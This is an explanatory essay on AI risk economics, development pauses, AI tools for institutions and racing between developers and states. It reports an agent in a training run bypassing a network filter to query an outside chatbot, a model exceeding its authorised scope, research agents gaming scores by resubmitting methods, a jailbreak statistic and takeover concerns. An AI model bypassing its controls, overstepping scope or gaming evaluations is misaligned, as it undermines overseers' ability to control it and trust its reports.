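Economists have asked the broader question of whether slower growth makes humanity safer at all. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to earlier models in which a society that stops growing is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, a society that stops growing still has to live with that risk indefinitely. Growth can bring protective technologies sooner, and as people get richer, they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

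Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give the model's formula for risk at any moment, which amounts to

risk = m × C^ε × x^β

C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety, and m, ε and β are positive constants. Suppose ε is 1 and β is 2. If consumption doubles while x stays at 1, the risk doubles. If people also give up 30 percent of output for safety, the risk is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 times its original level. Output has to grow nearly threefold for people to double their consumption and still give up that 30 percent, which is why wealth helps.

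Growth can therefore raise the yearly risk and still lower the total risk, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains in discussing Aschenbrenner's earlier version. With invented numbers, a risk of 0.3 percent a year for 20 years gives a total risk of 5.8 percent, while 0.2 percent a year for 40 years gives 7.7 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

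This supports fast AI development less than it may seem to. The 2024 version of the paper considers accelerating all sectors together, whereas a policy of restraint would slow frontier AI without slowing vaccines or clean energy. Reaching safety sooner also reduces only the risk that accumulates over time, because taking a dangerous step earlier does not make it safer.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compared growth directly with AI risk in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction in each year that people use it. Society decides how many years, T, to use it before stopping. If a year of life today is worth about six times what a person consumes in that year, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should choose T to maximise

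e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

In Jones's model, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is about one in three. But if each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before, which is also a standard assumption in economics, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would extend their lives, because the possible gain and the possible loss are then both measured in years of life.

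Neither model includes institutions in any detail. In Jones's model, society can switch AI off in exactly the right year, and everyone complies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result relies on a planner who chooses policy well, and Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent the later fall in risk. Neither model has a legislature that takes two years to act or a regulator that may misjudge an AI system. An economist therefore can't use either one to estimate the value of a better regulator, though both imply that it could be large, since their results assume that society can act on what it wants.

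### Carlsmith's case for building brakes

Carlsmith's framework has more room for institutions. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, from its safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three factors determine whether that happens:

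- *Safety progress* extends the range, for example through better control over what an AI system is trying to do.
- *Risk evaluation* tracks the range and the frontier, through tests, forecasts and structured arguments that a system is safe.
- *Capability restraint* holds the frontier back when necessary, through a developer's own caution, limits on chips, agreements or law.

He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still. All three draw on what he calls "backdrop capacity", which includes trustworthy institutions, good forecasting and the ability to resolve conflicts. Much institutional work therefore improves risk evaluation or makes restraint easier.

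Carlsmith's 2026 essay on restraining AI development mainly argues that safety research takes time, and that without enough time before each new stage, developers may build something that destroys humanity. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably hold AI development back for several years. He is most confident about "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down if the evidence shows it is necessary. He thinks delay has to cut the risk from AI by only about 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to be worthwhile, and that this is quite achievable for years, though maybe not for decades.

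He also criticises some supporters of restraint for sometimes writing as though it would be worthwhile even at a 1 percent risk, however slowly safety research is advancing, or as though it should last until someone proves that AI is safe. In the first row of the table above, waiting stops being worthwhile when the transition risk has fallen to about 1 percent, so even in that case, demanding near-certainty would delay AI for too long.

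A delay of that length may be impossible anyway. Restraint is feasible partly because frontier AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which depend on a few companies. But algorithms keep improving, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in about 27 months (log₂(10) × 8), and one with a hundredth would catch up in about 53. Algorithmic progress might slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could remain effective for a few years and perhaps somewhat longer. He thinks those years would also be the most valuable for safety research.

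Measures to slow AI development could be dangerous because they could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. But a rule that requires a long safety case favors companies that can afford to write one, so lawmakers would have to take care not to entrench the leading companies. The problem is worse between rival states, which have no regulator they both trust. An American developer's safety case might contain its most valuable secrets, and the United States would expect Chinese inspectors to pass them on. States could pool all their AI development in a single project, or one dominant power could enforce the limits, but either would give a few people great control over who may build AI.

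This is Carlsmith's main worry about how restraint could do harm. He also worries that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. He leaves both questions open, because unrestrained development could also concentrate power, and a delay would give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. He supports serious work on restraint but thinks it should not replace technical safety work.

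How long a pause should last also depends on what people would do with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who doubt that today's researchers can solve the problem, would use the time to make humans more intelligent. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade. He would rather use AI labour for safety research, which could achieve more in a short pause, but only if the pause let some AI research continue.

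### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company suspended reinforcement-learning training of the latest models it planned to deploy for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal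 tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations when it suspended higher-risk training that summer.

These pauses show that leading developers can stop expensive work when they are alarmed enough. They are weaker evidence that short pauses make AI much safer. OpenAI used the summer to strengthen its controls, yet an agent got around one of them 23 days after the large run was free to restart. This second incident was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, perhaps partly because of the new controls. But a few weeks of security repairs can't be expected to achieve what a year of research on AI systems' goals might. The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and what counted as safe enough to resume.

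There is also little sign that the pauses slowed the overall trend. In October, METR's assessment of Anthropic still pointed to rapid progress, as did OpenAI's tests of its own research agents.

Amodei asked for a longer slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, he argued that slower capability gains could give alignment, interpretability and testing another year or two. The essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). In Carlsmith's terms, both companies promised better risk evaluation, but restraint still depended on an agreement that nobody had made. Anthropic also has an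 interest in the terms, because an agreement that held every developer in place would keep it near the front.

Such an agreement would be hard to enforce without the US government, and President Trump was opposed. CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026) reported that Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

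More detailed proposals show how much a slowdown would depend on institutions. Gan describes four options from the AI Futures Project, with the group's example figures:

| Option | What the developer does | What an inspector must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Uses all its computing power to serve customers | That no chips are training or improving models |
| Compute floors | Reserves at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | How the developer classifies its use of chips |
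| Research lag | Uses only models at least nine months old for AI research | Which models its researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Keeps existential risk below 1 percent a month | The risk itself |

The pause is the clearest example of wasted time, because if every chip serves customers, safety knowledge in Gan's model does not grow during the pause, while existing AI systems remain in use. He therefore considers a variant in which the computing power freed from capabilities research goes to safety research. The risk ceiling is much harder to check than a number of chips, although it sounds the most precise, because assessors must measure a risk that experts can now only guess.

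The first three options all need an agency that knows where the large clusters of chips are and can check what they are doing. Such an agency takes years to build, and governments may run out of time. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including which world events and changes in AI development would make restraint harder. A government that is unsure whether it will want to slow AI down could still set up a register of large data centres and hire people who can audit them. The same staff could investigate accidents and test new models in the meantime.

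## Can AI help institutions improve in time?

AI can speed up institutions, for example by helping a ministry sort thousands of public comments or a safety researcher test dozens of ideas in a week. The timing model left this out because it treated the speed of institutions and the arrival of dangerous capabilities as separate quantities. If the help is substantial, capabilities work makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner but also helps institutions prepare for them faster. A government that froze AI development would then lose some of that help, and companies could claim to be providing it by accelerating development.

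### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

*AI for AI safety*, an essay by Carlsmith, describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help developers build stronger systems, which help even more with the next generation. In the safety loop, people use systems they can already trust to make stronger systems safe, then use those for safety work too. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it.

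Some of this AI labour would help institutions directly. AI could forecast a new model's effects for a regulator, or find a deal that two rival states both prefer to racing. It could also help design inspections that protect a developer's secrets, which would make an agreement between the United States and China easier to verify. But Carlsmith doubts that people worried about losing control of AI should concentrate on improving institutions in general, because the benefit for that risk is too diffuse.

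Carlsmith calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot", when AI systems are strong enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If society can pause only for a limited time, a pause at that point achieves more than an earlier one, because researchers can spend it working with very capable AI. It is also more dangerous, because the systems are closer to being uncontrollable and a developer who promised to race to that point and then pause might not do so. He adds that early restraint could make later restraint easier, since companies and officials would have had practice.

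The sweet spot may not exist, because systems that could transform safety research might already be able to take over. Or it might last too few months to matter. Carlsmith also worries that AI will be able to automate capabilities research long before it can do the safety work needed. That is plausible, because a developer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether an argument about a system's goals is sound.

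Some critics deny that there is a comparable safety loop. They argue that better AI labour helps capabilities research at least as much as safety research, and that companies have stronger reasons to use it for capabilities, so each advance leaves safety further behind. They think only a pause could give safety researchers an advantage. An optimist can reply that safety doesn't need an equal share of the labour. If AI systems did the work of three million expert researchers and developers assigned a fifth of that labour to safety, safety would get 100,000 researcher-years of work in two months. But this assumes that the systems would do good safety work even when nobody could check it, which is much of what safety researchers are trying to achieve.

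### What automated safety researchers have done

Researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley tested one part of the safety loop in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They gave AI agents ten known failures to fix in small models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

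Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its scores on several safety tests and tried again. The researchers hid one other test from the agents. They also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

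For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on the hidden test. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The humans submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the humans got one attempt without feedback, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored methods. But an agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, and starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

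Another trial came closer to Carlsmith's loop, because a weaker model worked on a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version's score on an audit covering all ten failures rose to 65 percent. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 percent.

All of these failures occurred on tasks with tests that a computer can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks that people struggle to supervise. AI systems doing this research could produce work that looks compelling but contains critical errors, even without trying to sabotage it, and developers would wrongly believe they had succeeded. Agents also cheat on tasks that people can score. Chen and colleagues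 detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

Speed may also be harder to sustain. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to test, but Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI works on a task for days. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

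### A threshold for society

The LessWrong essay *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* is more ambitious about institutions than Carlsmith. It proposes using AI to improve collective reasoning and coordination enough for society to avoid destroying itself. Such a society could delay building dangerous systems for as long as necessary, so the essay suggests this work might deserve higher priority than technical alignment.

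Its argument starts from the premise that basically nobody wants the world to end. If people cause a catastrophe anyway, they must have failed at coordinating, steering their institutions or understanding what was happening. A commenter objected that people might reason well and still not discover a crucial fact in time. The essay concedes that some people would knowingly gamble on advanced AI in the hope of medical advances that could save them or their families. Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily change their minds, because their choice depends on whose lives they count, as does Bostrom's analysis of people alive now.

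The next premise is that above some threshold of reasoning and coordination, society can largely eliminate the risk of destroying itself, perhaps permanently. Another commenter doubted this because there will always be more to learn. The essay's author agreed, and settled for a tipping point beyond which society can keep solving new problems as they come up. Even a dictatorship might be coherent enough to survive, so the author wants governments strong enough to prevent catastrophic misuse and voters strong enough to control them.

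The argument also depends on AI making radical improvements in coordination possible. One commenter compared AI with the internet, which made public decisions both better and worse, though someone in 1980 might have expected it to transform them. Another remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative, and thought it went wrong after Facebook began to maximise engagement and learned that rage increased it. If that history is right, AI's effect on institutions depends heavily on what companies train their models to maximise. A third commenter wanted technical researchers to prioritise reducing sycophancy, because a model that flatters officials will give them bad advice. Technical safety work of this kind would directly improve institutions.

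Slow adoption is also a problem, as the figures for US firms suggested. The essay's author answered that current models may be good enough for tools that everyone would have to use. Tasks that may need stronger models, such as international negotiation or oversight of AI companies, involve far fewer people. That makes the plan more realistic, though even a few users can be very hard to persuade. A Chinese negotiator, for example, has good reason to suspect that an American company's model favours its developer's side.

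Even if the tools work, they might produce a few factions that are each peaceful and well coordinated internally, but all wrong about something crucial and "at each other's throats". Tools that help members of a group agree with each other could make this worse. A better tool would reward people for agreeing with their opponents.

### Fact-checking, deliberation and forecasting

Users of Community Notes on X write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. An algorithm uses the ratings to estimate which users usually disagree, and displays a note only if users on both sides support it. A faction therefore can't publish its own notes simply by having more members.

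*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that didn't. Notes cut later reposts by 46.1 percent but total reposts by only 11.6 percent, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. Other evidence is mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a team that first found a 61 percent reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) suggests that notes may also do little to change people's habits.

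AI can help reduce the delay. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of notes rated helpful by 86 percent. The largest AI writer, which their own company runs, produced 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026 and received 22 percent of the ratings. An independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters who had judged every note on a post found the AI notes significantly more helpful.

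AI has also helped small groups find common ground. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects people's opinions on a political question, drafts statements that most of the group might endorse, and revises the drafts after members criticise them. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterwards, but that the revised statements tended to give minority views too much weight.

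The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the UK population in April and May 2023. Groups of four or five spent about 15 minutes on each question, without the fact-finding or expert testimony of a real citizens' assembly, as *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people can agree on a text than of whether they reach a wise decision. *Habermolt* (2026) also points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back.

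AI forecasting has improved faster. The forecasting site Metaculus has run a series of contests between its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. The professionals led by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead was 0.26 in summer 2026, far too small to show who was better. Four professionals still beat every individual bot. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a separate public competition, for the first time in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

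Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with AI on the institute's own questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Results were also close in the Metaculus contests, where AI competed against live human opponents. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, changed his mind within a year and now thinks they are close to human performance.

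An accurate forecast doesn't make an institution act. A health ministry that receives a forecast of a 30 percent chance of an epidemic still has to decide who may spend money on vaccines before the epidemic starts.

### AI delegates and who controls them

The political economist Andrew Hall proposes a wider programme in *Building Political Superintelligence*. He wants AI to inform voters and officials, to represent citizens between elections, and to operate under rules that its developers can't rewrite alone. An AI delegate could watch school board meetings, file comments on proposed regulations or claim benefits that its owner has overlooked.

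Hall's own experiments found problems at each stage. AI models in Japan advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because they could read its website but very little from established newspapers. An AI adviser on shareholder votes closely matched professional recommendations, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse its advice. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they accomplished almost nothing.

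Hall recommends trying AI delegates where failure would do little harm, such as in shareholder votes, and testing whether their stated values change over time. He worries about ownership too, because a citizen's delegate might have to file a complaint against the company that built it, and that company could alter the delegate's behaviour at any moment. He suggests something like a fiduciary duty, which would oblige the delegate to serve its user, with technical safeguards that make violations detectable. He also proposes that a company accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work, provided its competitors accept them too. As Hall recognises, no current developer would give up that much control lightly, so this proposal depends more on political pressure than on better models.

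### Persuasion

A model that can find and phrase information quickly is useful to propagandists as well as mediators. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI or human persuader.

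The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

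The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. But five to ten months later, the AI's influence on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The median conversation in the first experiment also lasted 14 minutes, and campaigns may struggle to hold people's attention that long without paying them.

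The danger for institutions is that AI improves advocacy faster than scrutiny. A legislator with an AI assistant can read more public comments, but may also receive far more of them, written by AI for paying lobbies. Community Notes and forecasting contests are partly protected, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other, and forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. A private conversation with a persuasive model has neither safeguard, so a faction could use such a model to spread its mistakes more effectively.

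### Does capabilities work count as institutional work?

The tools differ in how much they depend on further progress in AI.

| Tool | AI it needs | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which notes to display | An open-source algorithm, without a language model | Enough raters with different views |
| Writing notes | Recent language models | Raters' time |
| Drafting a group's common statement | Models available in 2023 | Participants' time, and officials willing to use the result |
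| Forecasting | Frontier models, plus search and extra data | Decision-makers who act on forecasts |
| Fixing known alignment failures | Frontier models | Good tests and ways to catch cheating |
| AI delegates for citizens | More reliable agents | Ownership, legal duties and public trust |

The first three tools mainly need adoption. The case that general capabilities work has helped is strongest for forecasting, because the best systems usually combine a frontier model with a program that guides the model's research, as *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains. There is a similar case for automated safety research. But it doesn't follow that building frontier models faster would leave institutions better prepared.

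Suppose again that institutions must gain ten points of readiness. They gain two points a year on their own, and AI tools add a quarter of a point a year for each unit of AI capability. Capability starts at zero, grows by one unit a year, and becomes dangerous at four units. Over those four years, institutions gain eight points on their own and two from the tools, so they are ready just in time.

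If developers double the pace, the danger arrives after two years. The tools are as good as before at every level of capability, but institutions have half as long to use them, so they gain only five points. The tools would have to be six times as helpful to make up the difference. These numbers are invented, but doubling the pace halves the gain however strongly AI helps, provided that readiness takes time to build and the danger arrives at a fixed level of capability.

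If designers make the tools twice as helpful without speeding up capabilities, institutions gain 12 points instead of 10. Institutions that start using each improvement a year late get only 1.1 points from the original tools instead of 2.

General capabilities work could still help with dangers whose timing doesn't depend on AI, such as a natural pandemic. Some narrower capabilities work should also count as institutional work, such as training a model to give officials well-calibrated probabilities or to tell them when they are wrong. An engineer who only makes the next frontier model arrive sooner has a much weaker claim to be doing institutional work. That engineer could instead help a health ministry connect an existing forecasting system to its emergency budget and record whether anyone acted on the forecasts.

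## What changes if companies and states are racing one another?

A developer that fears losing to its rivals has a reason to skip safety work it would otherwise do. If it spends three months on tests, a competitor may release first and win the customers, the government contracts or, on some accounts, lasting power. Racing among developers and states can affect whether safety research and institutions keep up with AI capabilities. The damage depends on how close the competitors are, how much each would mind losing, and what they know about one another.

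### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster when e is 1. When μ is large, skill matters more than recklessness, because a team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

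Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ, so its AI would succeed with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). These are equal when

s = Δ / e

The leader can raise its safety level only until the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40 percent. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

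At the other extreme, no team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers at the time were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. Giving up a little safety makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more dangerous. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ is at least en.

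In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the most risk. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
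| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely. A team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins, and the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. Knowing where the teams stand adds to the danger, because a team that sees it is nearly level with a rival knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

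Both results have exceptions. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams face a 67 percent chance of disaster when they know each other's capabilities and 78 percent when each knows only its own. If μ is 5, e is still 0.5 and each team knows only its own capabilities, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

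### How much is a small lead worth?

In this model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and varied how decisive a small lead is. A formula that economists often use for contests illustrates the idea:

A's chance of winning = a^k / (a^k + b^k)

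Here a and b are the two sides' performance, and k measures how decisive the race is. If A performs 10 percent better than B, it has a 52 percent chance of winning when k is 1, 72 percent when k is 10 and 95 percent when k is 30.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that information about rivals can lead states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In a forum post, *Information in risky technology races*, they add that a state with good information won't start a dangerous race merely because it wrongly believes it is behind.

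Whether AI developers should share their progress depends on how much a three-month lead matters. It could matter a great deal if AI systems soon do most AI research and the leader's advantage compounds. If rivals can instead copy each advance within months, the lead matters little, and openness about capabilities should make the race safer.

The danger also grows the more the eventual loser can affect safety, relative to the winner. Armstrong and colleagues leave this out, since only the winner's precautions matter in their model. In practice, a developer in third place can still release an AI model that helps someone make a virus, and that developer may have the strongest reason to cut corners.

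### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. It analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each played a company developing a technology. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied shared it.

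A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the player's share of unsafe moves, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for someone who was unsafe in every round.

The data supported neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general appetite for risk to predict unsafe choices.

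The game's rules may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a game of average length, nine rounds, a player who made one unsafe move against an opponent who made none would win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that player's setback risk would be only 10 percent. Almost any player therefore had a strong reason to make at least one unsafe move.

The other findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions made after the first round. The best predictor of a player's move was the rival's previous move. When two players were level and one had just made a safe move, the odds that this player's next move would be unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. This result held in every version of the analysis.

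The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was much less robust. When both players had just been safe, those who were ahead were less likely to become unsafe. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis included each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) if it didn't. When a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

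The experiment can show that people with no special taste for risk will often choose a dangerous option when the rules reward speed, and that unsafe moves tend to follow a rival's unsafe moves. It can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because there were no players without a rival to compare them with. It also can't show that one player's move caused the next, since both depended on everything earlier in the game. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits, yet their main advice to policymakers is to reduce competitive pressure, which they didn't vary in the experiment.

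Unlike the online volunteers, a laboratory also has several competitors, a reputation and a board. Its failures can hurt outsiders, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it. The players saw each other's moves and accumulated risk on a screen, while OpenAI can see when Anthropic releases a model but has to guess how many tests Anthropic skipped. If companies do tend to copy one another, they can also copy precautions, as Altman did when he promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

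### Are the United States and China racing?

In 2025 the Trump administration called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes the plan's opening claim that the country is racing for "global dominance", and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan called for removing barriers to innovation. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has drawn the conclusion that safety researchers fear most, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

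American officials have disagreed about what winning the AI race means. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the Biden administration worried that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, would gain lasting dominance, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips. People who agree that America should win can therefore want opposite policies on chips, the most important input to AI.

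Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more careful case for staying ahead. It describes a continuing contest for advantage and concedes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It recommends that the US tighten controls on chips and stop distillation attacks, in which a developer uses fake accounts to collect a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

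Its strongest premise is that even a temporary lead can matter a great deal if people can use a new capability immediately. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything similar. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models.

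Anthropic adds that a close race would pressure companies to release models without prudent safety measures, and could make governments reluctant to regulate. In the formula s = Δ/e, too, a bigger lead allows the leader to be safer, but that lead is over its closest rival, whatever the rival's nationality. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, a small number of American companies share the frontier. A two-year lead over China would do little to reduce the pressure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put on one another, unless the US government used the time to regulate all three.

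Arbel and Tokson reply that such leads don't last, because knowledge about AI leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 four months later. Racing ahead can therefore help competitors advance too. A country could win for good only by using a temporary advantage to disable the other permanently, which Arbel and Tokson consider a catastrophe in itself.

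Anthropic's own evidence partly supports Arbel and Tokson, since the company says China has been able to keep up because of distillation and smuggled chips. The two sides may be closer on hardware. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which require huge investment and know-how that is hard to copy. They also accept that self-improving AI could make a lead last longer, though they doubt it would progress fast enough.

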